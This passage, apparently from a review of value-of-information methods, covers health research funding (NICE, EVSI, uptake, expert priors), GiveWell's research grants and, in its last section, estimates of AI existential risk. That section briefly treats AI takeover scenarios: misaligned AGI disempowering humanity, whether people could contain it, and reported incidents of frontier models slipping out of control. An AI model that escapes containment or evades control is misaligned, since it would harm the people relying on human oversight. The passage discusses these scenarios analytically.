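The James Lind Alliance's method was the most common, used in 22 of the 78 exercises. The Alliance is a British body that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions. Another 19 exercises used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. These methods can reveal concerns that a model would miss, such as a symptom that bothers patients but that trials rarely measure. They are less good at comparing costs with benefits. Only 15 exercises considered cost-effectiveness,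 and 53 described no formal criteria.

Five of the six quantitative exercises used VOI, but that count overstates how much networks use it. One was theoretical, one was a case study, one was Andronis and colleagues' analysis of two old grant applications, and two came from the SWOG project. Carlson and colleagues' part of that project appears to be the only one of the 78 exercises in which reviewers saw VOI estimates while judging live proposals.

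The review by Morton and colleagues has gaps. They included only work in English, and one person did most of the screening. They also left out guidelines written from the funders' point of view, and ordinary funding panels seldom publish how they ranked their bids. They partly made up for this by checking the websites of 39 funders and trial networks. Eighteen of these had information about setting priorities. Of those eighteen, one used payback or VOI and seven didn't describe their method. Routine funding decisions may well involve even less calculation than the published exercises.

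### Why so little use?

A lack of skill and time is the usual explanation for the method's limited use, and it is partly right. Morton and colleagues suggest that few people in the trials community have the technical knowledge, and participants in the Dutch workshop agreed that a lack of skills was a barrier. Expertise was concentrated in Britain. At least four of the 25 VOI reports from 2004 to 2013 had an author who had worked on the original pilot for the NHS programme.

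But this can't explain why so many teams with a probabilistic model left out the EVPI. An analyst can calculate it from the existing runs in a spreadsheet within a few minutes.

Computing time is a better explanation for the missing EVSIs, since calculating one could once take weeks. But if that had been the main obstacle, the number of EVSIs should have risen as faster methods appeared, and it seems to have stayed about the same or fallen. The faster methods may have come too late to affect the second count, since HTA projects can take years to report and ISPOR's guidance dates only from 2020.

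Committees may also dislike having a formula make their decisions. At SWOG, fewer than half of the members who answered the survey wanted to keep the analysis. Committees don't object to all numbers, since participants scored or ranked topics numerically in 45 of the 78 exercises that Morton and colleagues reviewed. But those scores mostly recorded the participants' own opinions, whereas a VOI estimate comes from someone else's model and may contradict them. The estimate doesn't have to bind the committee, though. NICE has used cost per QALY for years within a range that leaves committees room for other considerations, and it could treat an EVPI the same way.

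The split between the bodies that approve drugs and those that fund research probably also reduces demand for VOI. A NICE committee may see little point in calculating what a study is worth if another organisation has to pay for it. But the split is unlikely to be the main reason, because VOI is also uncommon in two cases where the roles are closer together. The NIHR's HTA programme commissions economic models for NICE and also funds trials, but few of its reports include an estimate of what a trial would be worth. Managed access links the decision on a medicine to a plan for collecting data, but its checks don't include VOI.

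Doubt about EVPI estimates is more reasonable than advocates sometimes allow. NICE distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the structure of the model, the choice of data, and the precision of each input. Analysts put probability distributions on the inputs, but they often explore structure and data choice by rerunning the model under other assumptions. An EVPI calculated from the standard runs then covers only the precision of the inputs. If a committee's main worry is whether a cancer drug keeps working after the trial ends, the EVPI could be low because the model assumes that it does.

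Committees already use the cost per QALY, which comes from the same model, and that is a fair argument for using the EVPI too. But the EVPI can be more fragile. In the NICE pilot, changing the options and trials in the model of heart drugs raised the EVPI from £20 million to £389 million, while the best treatment stayed the same. A committee could sensibly use such a model to choose a treatment without trusting it as a guide to what research is worth.

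These explanations overlap, but a simpler one fits the British record best. Nobody is required to do the calculation, and the people best placed to do it often have no reason to. In a single technology appraisal, the company owns the model and wants a favourable decision. An EVPI would put a monetary value on the uncertainty about its own drug, and uncertainty makes the committee more cautious. An independent team writing for NICE has no such conflict, but it has a deadline, and its required analyses don't include VOI.

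The Dutch requirement could test this. If the main obstacle was a lack of demand, Dutch submissions should contain competent VOI analyses. If it was a lack of skill, many of the analyses will be missing or wrong. If agencies receive good analyses but make the same decisions as before, that would suggest doubt or reluctance among the people who read them.

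## Methods studies: which inputs decide the answer

Andronis and colleagues valued the lung cancer trial at £9.3 million when they compared VOI with payback. A year earlier, Andronis and Barton (2015), in *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation*, had valued a trial of the same two drugs at £25 million. Both papers estimated an EVSI, so most of the gap must come from the analysts' inputs. A committee that distrusts such figures has good reason to ask where each input came from.

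### Eight inputs

An analyst needs the eight inputs in the table to calculate an EVSI. Most of the numbers come from clinical studies and routine records of services and prices. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, explains that analysts ask experts when no such data exist. No review seems to have graded all eight inputs, so the last column is a rough judgment.

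| Input | Where health analysts get it | How good it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Options to choose between | Current practice, guidelines, the treatments under appraisal | Good, if nobody leaves out a serious rival |
| Model linking evidence to outcomes | An existing cost-effectiveness model, or a new one | Fair for the years that trials cover, weaker for the rest of a patient's life |
| Prior for each input | Earlier trials, patient registers and price lists, with experts filling the gaps | Good where several trials exist, doubtful where experts have to guess |
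| Common value scale | QALY weights from surveys, and the health system's threshold | Good, because it is public and the same for every treatment |
| Effective population | Counts of new cases, existing patients or operations | Good within one country |
| Time horizon | Convention, often 5 or 10 years | Poor |
| Uptake rate | Usually nowhere: most analysts assume that every patient gets the better treatment | Poor |
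| Probability model of the study's data | The study's design and standard statistical distributions | Good for a tidy randomised trial, weaker for other studies |

An analyst can do part of the calculation without a value scale. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health impact modelling* explains that VOI also applies to estimation, where the benefit of a study is a more precise figure. The analyst can therefore identify which input is worth measuring better. But a gain in precision has no price, so the analyst can't subtract the cost of the study from it.

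Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates*, searched the medical literature for every choice that could affect a VOI result. In 79 papers on methods they found 16, which they grouped into seven items:

- the health economic model and the evidence in it
- whose costs and benefits count
- the method of calculation
- present uptake, and how research would change it
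- the population that benefits, including the time horizon and the countries covered
- future changes in prices, evidence and rival treatments
- the design and cost of the proposed study, including the cost of reversing a decision.

They also checked a quarter of the papers that simply applied VOI, and found nothing to add.

Analysts make several of these choices implicitly. If they don't mention uptake, they have in effect assumed that every eligible patient will get the better treatment as soon as the results come out, and leaving out prices, rival treatments or other research amounts to assuming that none of these will change within the time horizon. Koffijberg and colleagues conclude that funders shouldn't set priorities by simply comparing figures in euros or dollars from different analyses. This is a problem for the method, because its main attraction is a common scale. The problem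 is smaller when one team values all the proposals using the same conventions, as the SWOG analysts did.

Koffijberg and colleagues chose not to rank the 16 choices by importance. The only way to see how much each one matters is to look at individual cases.

### How many patients the result reaches

The review found that analysts often use time horizons of five or ten years without justifying them. Doubling the horizon can much more than double a study's estimated value, because the study takes up part of that time. If a trial takes four years to report, a five-year horizon leaves one year of patients to benefit, and a ten-year horizon leaves six. After discounting at 3.5% a year, the trial is worth five and a half times as much with the longer horizon.

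A horizon stands in for the events that make results less useful. A better treatment may arrive, a patent may expire and the price fall, or another study may answer the question first. Analysts can sometimes model these events directly, since patent dates and lists of ongoing trials are public. Where they can't, Koffijberg and colleagues suggest that a standard set of horizons would at least make estimates comparable. But a standard horizon would overvalue research in fast-moving fields, where results go out of date soonest. Andronis and colleagues, for example, expected the results of the prostate cancer trial they valued to stay useful for two years, so a ten-year horizon would have been far too long.

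Counting patients in only one country has the opposite effect. A British trial can change treatment in Canada too, so a national estimate usually understates the trial's value to the world. The NHS may reasonably ignore patients elsewhere when it spends its own budget, but if every country does the same, some trials that would be good value for them collectively will not happen.

Analysts pay even less attention to uptake than to the horizon. Grimm, Dixon and Stevens (*Are we over-estimating the value of further research?*) reviewed 29 analyses that had multiplied a value per patient by a population. Of these, 27 made no adjustment for uptake. One of the other two used a fixed rate of 67%, and the other assumed that 50% of patients would get the recommended treatment on present evidence and 64% with perfect information. None of the analyses allowed for uptake growing over time, although NICE's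 reports suggest that new treatments spread gradually through the NHS.

This was a small search, mostly of one database, and it dates from 2013. Grimm and colleagues accept that full uptake is a fair assumption for a ceiling like the EVPI, but it is harder to defend for an EVSI.

Andronis and Barton's lung cancer model compared cisplatin with carboplatin, each of which was given to about half the patients. With a QALY valued at £30,000, cisplatin's expected net benefit was £680 per patient higher, but there was a 42% chance that carboplatin was the better choice. For a population of 5,680 patients a year over five years, a trial of 900 patients had an EVSI of £25.0 million.

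That figure assumes that doctors always prescribe the drug the evidence favours. Without the trial, every patient gets cisplatin, and with it, every patient immediately gets whichever drug the trial favours. Andronis and Barton started instead from the actual 50:50 split and assumed that the favoured drug's share of patients would rise by five percentage points a year, reaching 75% after five years. This reduced the value of the trial to £8.0 million. If the trial cost £10 million, a funder would expect to gain £15 million using the first figure but lose almost £2 million using the second.

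Allowing for uptake can also raise the value of a trial. Half the patients were already getting the drug that looked worse, so a trial that only confirmed cisplatin's advantage would do some good by changing doctors' minds. An ordinary EVSI excludes this benefit. If every doctor followed the trial at once, the gain over actual practice would be £34 million, more than the ordinary EVSI and even the EVPI of £31 million. Koffijberg and colleagues similarly argue that if doctors respond to the strength of the evidence, a trial can be worth running even when it is unlikely to change the official advice.

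A funder might get some of that gain without a trial. Moving every patient to cisplatin on the existing evidence would be worth £9.0 million, slightly more than the trial with realistic uptake. A campaign to change prescribing wouldn't reach every doctor, but it might cost much less than a trial. Andronis and Barton assumed that the 50:50 split would last for five years without the research, and much of the £8.0 million depends on that assumption.

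They took their uptake rates from discussions with experts in commissioning cancer treatment, not from data. The horizon was just as important. With two years instead of five, the adjusted value drops to about £3.5 million, and with 20 years it rises to £23 million. None of this would have changed the decision on the real lung cancer trial, because its researchers asked for only £0.34 million. If a study is cheap, an estimate can be several times too high and still lead to the right decision. Further methods for the adjustment, such as the one in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021), still require someone to forecast what doctors will do.

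### When the model itself may be wrong

Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's equations rather than the numbers that go into them. Much of it concerns the years after the trials end. Trials typically cover five years or less, according to *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, so modellers have to decide what happens to a drug's benefit after that.

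Analysts also must decide how finely to divide a disease into stages. One model of coronary artery disease might treat all patients alike, while another might separate those at high risk from those at low risk. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling* cites models of breast cancer and chickenpox vaccination in which the choice of structure changed the recommendation. This choice can change the value of research even more, as it did for the flu drugs in the NICE pilot.

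One way to price this doubt is to treat the choice of model as another uncertain input. For example, a drug might be worth £3,000 per patient if its effect lasts for life, but lose £1,000 if the effect stops after five years. An analyst who uses only one of these models and is certain about everything else will find that more evidence is worth nothing. If the analyst gives each model a 50% chance, the drug has an average net benefit of £1,000 per patient. Finding out which model is right is then worth £500 per patient, because there is a 50% chance that it avoids a £1,000 loss. If the lifelong effect gets a 90% chance, this value falls to £100.

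The weights therefore determine the answer, but the data are often not enough to set them. Both models may fit the first five years equally well and differ only in their later predictions. Another five-year trial would then be worth nothing on this question, however many patients it recruited. Following the patients from the old trial for longer might settle it at a fraction of the cost.

Averaging also works only if a reasonably good model is on the list. *When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) develops a method that needs only one model. For each step in the model's calculations, the analyst asks how far the result could be from the truth even if all the inputs were correct. The analyst then adds an error term to each step, gives it a probability distribution, and runs the probabilistic analysis as usual. The EVPPI of an error term is the most that improving that part of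 the model could be worth. People can judge these errors only crudely, so the distributions should be wide.

The result shows where a model needs more work, which an ordinary EVPI can't do. But the many extra distributions are judgments too. Most VOI analyses still cover only part of the uncertainty. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (October 2026) lists structural uncertainty among four kinds of uncertainty and variation in health decisions, but calculates the value of resolving only two of the others, uncertainty about the inputs and unexplained differences between patients.

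### Asking experts for a prior

When data are thin, the prior has to come from people. The details of formal elicitation vary, but a typical exercise goes like this:

1. The analyst recruits several experts and gives them all the same summary of the evidence.
2. The questions concern things the experts could in principle observe, such as how many of 100 patients would relapse within a year.
3. Each expert works alone at first, and gives the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess. Starting with the best guess tends to produce a range that is too narrow.
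4. The expert then divides up the range, for example by placing 20 counters, each worth 5% of the probability, on a grid of possible values.
5. The analyst fits a distribution to the answers and shows the expert what it implies, and the expert can revise it.
6. The analyst averages the experts' distributions, or the experts discuss their differences and agree on one.

*It's Not the Model, It's the Way You Use It*, a commentary, argues that modelling new health technologies can be scientific. Once the judgments behind a model are explicit, others can contest them and update them as evidence arrives. The commentary also repeats a warning about "pseudo-certainty", the risk that a model built on fragments of data will give results that look more certain than they are.

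Experts are well calibrated if the truth falls inside their 90% ranges about 90% of the time. Experiments on judgment have repeatedly found that people's ranges are too narrow. Health economists seldom compare elicited distributions with later trial results, so there seems to be little direct evidence on whether the priors in VOI analyses are too narrow as well. An analyst can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. But someone who is good at estimating known relapse rates may not be good at predicting the effect of a new drug.

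Overconfidence does more harm in a VOI analysis than in the choice of treatment. In the invented drug example, halving the prior's spread left the choice of drug unchanged but made the trial no longer worth its cost. Overconfident experts therefore tend to make research look less valuable than it is.

How the analyst combines the experts' estimates can matter just as much. Suppose one expert expects a drug to be £1,000 per patient better than usual care and another expects it to be £600 worse, each with a standard deviation of £300. Using either expert alone, the EVPI is less than £3 per patient, because each is almost sure which treatment is better. If the analyst averages the two distributions, the drug looks £200 better, with nearly an even chance that it is worse, and the EVPI is about £300. If the experts instead talk until they agree on £200 with a standard deviation of £300, the EVPI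 is £45. Both methods lead the analyst to recommend the drug, but averaging makes the value of research more than six times as high.

The averaged figure seems the most sensible of the three. When two well-informed people are sure of opposite conclusions, their disagreement is good evidence that nobody knows the answer, and a compromise between them hides that uncertainty.

### Lost patients and unrandomised studies

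EVSI calculations usually simulate a trial in which every patient stays until the end. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, simulated trials in which half the outcomes are missing. This is a severe test, since a review they cite put the average loss at about a fifth, though some trials lost more than 60%. They used a simple invented model with a trial of 100 patients and a more realistic model of chemotherapy side effects with a trial of 1,000.

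How much the EVSI fell depended on why the data were missing. In some simulations, a patient's chance of dropping out depended only on age and the number of other illnesses. Statisticians can deal with this fairly well by predicting the missing outcomes from those of similar patients, and the EVSI fell by 13% in the simple model and 10% in the chemotherapy model. In other simulations, dropping out also depended on the outcome, as when patients who feel worse stop coming to appointments. Predictions from the remaining patients are then biased, and the EVSI fell by 29% in the simple model and 19% in the chemotherapy model.

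Researchers normally recruit extra people to allow for dropouts, twice as many if they expect to lose half. Benetti and colleagues found that this wasn't enough, even when dropping out had nothing to do with the outcome. To restore the original value, the small trial needed about 210 patients instead of 200, and the large one about 2,450 instead of 2,000. Recruiting more patients of the same kind doesn't remove bias caused by missing data.

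The same three researchers then looked at observational studies, in which doctors, rather than chance, decide who gets each treatment. These studies are often cheaper and easier than trials, and managed access relies partly on such data. But confounding can bias their results. If doctors give a new drug mainly to younger patients, who tend to do better anyway, the drug will look better than it is.

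In *Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026), Benetti and colleagues began with simulated randomised trials. They removed mainly older patients from the treated group and younger ones from the comparison group, then corrected the imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds of patients who had become scarce. This correction removes the bias but makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few patients. In the simple model, an observational study needed about 180 patients to be worth as much as a randomised trial of 100. In the chemotherapy model, it needed about 2,250 to match a trial of 1,000. The usual formula for adjusting the sample size gave only 1,792.

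The larger study could still be the better buy. If fixed costs are similar, an observational study of 2,250 patients costs less than a trial of 1,000 as long as each patient costs less than 44% as much. Collecting data from routine records can easily be that cheap.

But the conditions were favourable, because age was the only cause of the imbalance and the simulated researchers had recorded everyone's age. Real doctors also choose treatments for reasons that no database contains, such as how frail a patient looks, and a bigger sample can't correct for something nobody measured. The extra 80 and 1,250 patients are therefore best read as lower bounds on how many more patients a study would need without randomisation.

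### When analysts can't agree on a prior

All of these methods end with a single prior. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) replaces it with the set of every prior that the evidence allows. The analyst calculates the value of information under each prior and reports the lowest and highest values. Iskandar tried this on the choice between standard care and a more expensive drug that helps keep patients with chemotherapy side effects out of hospital.

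There were three defensible readings of the evidence on how well the drug works, two sources for the risk of going into hospital without it, and two for the risk of dying there, which makes 12 combinations. An ordinary analysis would use only one. In Iskandar's reference combination, the drug was better by about £150 per patient and the EVPI was £329. Across all 12, the EVPI ranged from £84 to £514. The preferred treatment also changed, from the drug when the analyst relied on the trial evidence alone to standard care on the most cautious reading.

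An analyst who ran only the 12 combinations would find a maximum EVPI of £349. The top of the range, £514, comes from mixing two combinations that favour different treatments, with weights of 37% and 63%. Mixing them raises the EVPI because it leaves the treatments exactly tied, as happened with the two confident experts.

Whether mixtures belong in the set is debatable. If the analysts think one of the 12 priors is right but have no basis for weighting them, a mixture is a belief that none of the analysts holds. Including mixtures can change whether research seems worth funding. If research cost £400 for each patient it affected, none of the 12 priors would justify it, but some mixtures might.

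Iskandar compares the range with three possible costs of research:

| Cost per patient affected | Verdict with the reference prior | Verdict with the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Could be worthwhile | Could be worthwhile under every prior |
| £250 | Could be worthwhile | Depends on the prior |
| £800 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile under any prior |

For an effective population of 10,000, these would be studies costing £0.5 million, £2.5 million and £8 million. Analysts who can't agree on a prior may still agree to reject the £8 million study and go on to design a £0.5 million one. For the £2.5 million study, they would have to settle their disagreement first. The method can't settle it for them, but it can identify what they need to resolve, which in this case is mainly how to read the evidence on the drug's effect.

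An EVPI can show at most that further research could be worthwhile. The EVSI of a particular trial can also vary widely. With 2,000 patients per arm, it was about £320 per patient under the reference prior, but ranged from £78 to £339 across the 12 combinations.

A funder that wants one number needs a rule for making decisions when the priors disagree. A cautious health system might judge each treatment by its average net benefit under the least favourable prior, and choose the treatment with the highest result. Under that rule, perfect information in the chemotherapy example was worth £189 per patient.

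Such a rule can also make research look more valuable than it would be under any single prior. Iskandar gives an example with two treatments and two states of the world. Each treatment gains 1 unit in one state and loses 1 in the other, and there is no information about which state is more likely. Under any single prior, perfect information is worth at most 1 unit. But the cautious decision maker expects to lose 1 unit by choosing now and to gain 1 by choosing with perfect information, and so values that information at 2 units.

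The analysts also have to agree on which priors to include. If they include every conceivable prior, the verdict on most studies will depend on which prior is used, but leaving out an inconvenient one will make them seem to agree more than they do. For example, if Iskandar had dropped the most cautious assumption about the drug's effect, seven of the remaining eight combinations would have favoured the drug, and the eighth would have been nearly a tie.

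## Estimates made with thinner evidence: charities, forecasts and AI risk

Health analysts usually have trials to work from, though they may disagree about how to read them. Charities in poor countries often have only one or two, and nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe caused by AI. People in the charity and AI risk fields have still tried to estimate the value of information.

### A study that couldn't change the grant

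GiveWell, an American organisation, researches charities and recommends where to donate. It compares programmes with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. A programme rated "10x cash" does ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's transfers.

The forum post *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* calculates that knowing GiveDirectly's exact cost-effectiveness before dividing money among GiveWell's recommended charities would be worth almost nothing. The information would pay for itself only if the funding at stake were 7 trillion times the cost of obtaining it.

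Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao replaced the single figures in GiveWell's models with probability distributions. Their 95% range for GiveDirectly runs from 0.5 to 2 times GiveWell's own figure for cash. Helen Keller International had the highest average, at 18 times that figure, with a range of 14 to 24. The two ranges are so far apart that no plausible finding about GiveDirectly would change which charity gets the grant.

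A reader of the GiveDirectly post doubted that anyone could be so certain, since the calculation assumes that the model is right. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is badly wrong and GiveDirectly is twice as good as the best alternative. Finding out would then be worth 0.1% of the money at stake, so the funding would need to be only 1,000 times the cost of the study. The study would still be a poor buy for most donors, but the 7 trillion figure mainly reflects how thin the tails of the distributions are.

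Nolan and colleagues also calculated the EVPI for five of GiveWell's top charities together. It was about 11% of the budget, and nearly all of that came from one charity, New Incentives, which pays parents in northern Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated. New Incentives' average, about 16x, was lower than Helen Keller's, but its range ran from 4x to 35x, so it could easily have been the better choice. The team admits to an "aesthetic bias". When a distribution had very long tails, they assumed they had made a mistake and changed it. This matters because much of the value of information comes from the tails.

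### Pricing a trial of eyeglasses

GiveWell makes its own estimates when it considers paying for research. It is better placed to use them than NICE because it funds studies and decides where the money goes afterwards. According to *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025), GiveWell spends about $10 million a year on new randomised trials.

One of these trials tests whether glasses for working-age adults with poor near vision raise household spending and quality of life in India and Kenya. GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine — RCT of Eyeglass Provision* describes a grant of up to $4.8 million, of which another funder paid $1 million. The table gives the main inputs from GiveWell's spreadsheet for the case where GiveWell's money would otherwise go to programmes 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

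| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to GiveWell | $3.8m | The grant |
| Chance of funding glasses without a trial | 70% | Judgment |
| Yearly spending on glasses, if funded | $34.4m | Rough guess: estimated need divided by four |
| Years of funding | 10 | Assumption |
| Chance that the trial fails | 5% | Assumption |
| Chance that a completed trial puts glasses above 10x | 70% | Judgment |
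| Cost-effectiveness after a good result | 11x | Best guess |
| Cost-effectiveness after a bad result | 9x | Best guess |

The trial could lead GiveWell to fund glasses when it otherwise wouldn't have, or to stop funding them when it otherwise would have. Each has a 20% chance, and either would move money to something better by 1x cash. GiveWell repeated the calculation for funding bars of 8x and 12x, and the weighted average came to 14x. It then subtracted 20% for the risk of a misleading result and 10% for the chance that someone else would have paid, and added 20% for the trial's influence on other funders, which brought the estimate to 13x.

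The spreadsheet appears to count one set of probabilities twice. The 20% chance of stopping already includes the 70% chance that GiveWell would have funded glasses, but the $24 million a year redirected is $34.4 million multiplied by that 70% again. The other half of the calculation has the same problem. Counting each probability once would double the estimate to about 28x before the adjustments. The trial looked worth funding either way, but the same mistake could lead a funder to reject a weaker proposal.

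The inputs also conflict with GiveWell's present estimate for glasses, which is 13x. Before a trial, the average of the possible later estimates should equal the present one, but a 70% chance of 11x and a 30% chance of 9x average only 10.4x. The difference strongly affects whether GiveWell should wait for the results, a question raised in *Seeing clearly*, a critique of its research on glasses. At 13x, each year of withholding $34.4 million from glasses loses about as much as $100 million of cash transfers would achieve, roughly the whole value of the trial after correcting the double count. At 10.4x, the yearly loss is equivalent to only about $14 million of cash transfers. The trial in Kenya runs until March 2029, according to the trial registry ISRCTN.

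The calculation doesn't include sample size, so a trial of 200 people would get the same value as a trial of 20,000, apart from whatever GiveWell chose to subtract for misleading results. Because the chance of each result is set by hand, the method is closer to payback than to an EVSI.

### When the long shot came in

The trial of New Incentives has finished, so GiveWell's forecast can be compared with the result. In 2019 GiveWell gave the programme a 50% chance of being below 5x cash and a 5% chance of being around 10x. The remaining research and the charity's running costs came to $3.85 million. GiveWell assumed that a good result would lead to $15 million a year in funding for ten years, and valued the information at 11x cash. Nearly a third of that value came from a scenario, given a 5% chance, in which GiveWell's other options had fallen to 2x.

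According to Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?*, the trial found that the payments raised the share of fully vaccinated children by 1.7 times as much as GiveWell had expected. More than $100 million in grants followed. GiveWell (2020) rated the programme at about 11x when it began to expand. In a review published in July 2025, GiveWell raised this to about 22x for the original three states, mainly because costs had fallen. The 2019 forecast included no outcome above 10x, so it left out much of the eventual upside.

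In another of Brown's examples, GiveWell put $250,000 towards a study of No Lean Season, a programme to help poor people travel for seasonal work. The effect was much smaller than in earlier trials, so GiveWell dropped the programme, to which it would probably have sent $5 million a year. Brown chose these examples because they show research changing a decision, so they can't show whether GiveWell's probabilities are right on average.

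GiveWell didn't attempt a detailed estimate of the value of one of its most influential studies because it thought much of the benefit was too intangible (GiveWell, 2018). The study surveyed people in poor communities about how they value saving a life against having more money. Before the survey, GiveWell valued preventing the death of a child under five at 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. Afterwards it used 100, which changed the ranking of life-saving programmes against cash. A standard VOI calculation uses a fixed value scale, so research that might change the scale has no obvious price.

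### From 18.7% to 1.6%

No trial or track record shows how likely advanced AI is to permanently disempower humanity, so every estimate starts from opinions. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, treats those opinions much as a health analyst treats the inputs to a decision model. The economist wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the risk at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

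The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps to happen in turn. The author asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives exist to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
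| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

The author then ran 5,000 simulations. Each drew one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The results cluster at the low end because a single low answer makes the product small. If one step has a 1% chance, the total can't exceed 1%.

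The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. The author converted each simulated risk to odds, averaged the logarithms, and converted the result back to a probability. Critics objected that a funder shouldn't act on this probability. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Over many such cases, catastrophe would happen 25.5% of the time, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, so an insurer who based premiums on it would lose money.

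The ordinary average is the right one for a bet or a decision to spend money on safety, though there are reasonable arguments for using the geometric mean to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. Here the ordinary average should be about 18.7%, because the average of a product of independent draws equals the product of their averages. One critic put the ordinary average of the essay's results at 9.65%, which is still six times the headline figure. The author replied that the real finding was the spread, which any average hides.

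The draws may not be independent, as the author acknowledges. Someone who thinks alignment is hard probably also thinks a misaligned system would be hard to stop. Suppose half the respondents answer 10% to two questions and the other half answer 90% to both. Pairing their answers at random and multiplying them gives an average risk of 25%, but keeping each person's answers together gives 41%.

### When the spread matters

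Another reply was that replacing a single probability with a distribution adds nothing unless it affects a choice. For example, a safeguard that would halve the risk of catastrophe might cost as much as society would pay to cut the risk by three percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the safeguard cuts it by five points and is worth buying.

Suppose the 10% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 1% and 19%. The safeguard is still worth buying on present evidence. But if the true risk is 1%, it removes only half a point of risk, for a net loss equivalent to 2.5 points. Finding out first is worth 1.25 points, because it avoids that loss half the time. If the two possibilities are 9% and 11%, the information is worth nothing, because the safeguard is a good buy either way. The information is also worth nothing if no study could tell the possibilities apart before someone has to choose.

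The essay claims that information of this kind would save "potentially trillions of dollars" of spending on safety infrastructure if the world turned out to be low-risk. In the author's analysis, the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain a misaligned AGI, because answers to that question best separate the safe simulations from the dangerous ones. This is a reasonable way to look for important questions, but the essay doesn't compare the cost and effect of particular safeguards or describe a study that would settle the containment question. The trillions are therefore a guess, not the result of a VOI calculation.

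Later surveys have not made low estimates more credible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 AI risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from each above 5%, even with practical measures to reduce it, and above 10% for several, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. The list also covers harms such as inequality and environmental damage, so these figures aren't an update of the 1.6%.

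Opinions also go out of date quickly. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of the national security community in which many respondents said they had revised their predictions in recent months. Several cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control of frontier models happened after the survey closed. An analyst who used this year's survey as a prior might have to replace it before the study it justified was finished.

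### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the near-term events that would be most informative about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and each named events that would shift their estimate of that risk. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions and, after a quick screening, put a small selection to eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%.

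For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of extinction risk if it did. The team scored the question by how far the answer would move the participant's estimate:

score = P(yes) × shift if yes + P(no) × shift if no

The shift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The team divided the score by its maximum, which a participant would reach by learning for certain whether extinction will happen. For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. If that happened, the superforecaster would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. The question therefore scores 25% of the maximum.

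That one answer accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the group's average for the question, which at 3.6% was the highest average for any 2030 question. The most informative question overall for the superforecasters was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. For the experts, it was whether anyone would have built an aligned AGI by 2070. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, but the 2030 questions from the interviews, taken together, were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025).

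McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures how much an answer is expected to change beliefs, not how much it would improve a decision. The experts gave a 37% chance of a yes to the 2030 question on AI shutting people out, and a yes would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk. If their averages were one person's beliefs, that person would put the risk at about 32% after a yes and 8% after a no. The safeguard in the example above is worth buying whenever the risk is over 6%, so that person would buy it after either answer, and the answer would be worth nothing to the decision. If the safeguard cost twice as much, it would be worth buying only above 12%. A no would then change the decision, and the answer would be worth about 1.3 points of risk if the decision could wait until 2030.

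The score also doesn't account for when the answer arrives. The experts' favourite question resolves in 2070, too late for most decisions that a funder faces now. Still, the method estimates the chance of each result and what people would believe after seeing it, two inputs that an EVSI needs and that are hard to get elsewhere. An analyst would have to add the options, their costs and a value for the outcomes. The questions would also have to be about studies a funder can buy rather than events it has to wait for.

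Even without a new study, two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The average estimate among the seven superforecasters in the later survey was 0.94%. In August 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus opened ten questions from the project to the public. Once those questions resolve, readers can check whether forecasters update as much as they expected to.

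### Asking researchers what to fund

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked researchers directly which work deserves money. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated only areas they knew. On a five-point scale, they said how far they agreed with two statements:

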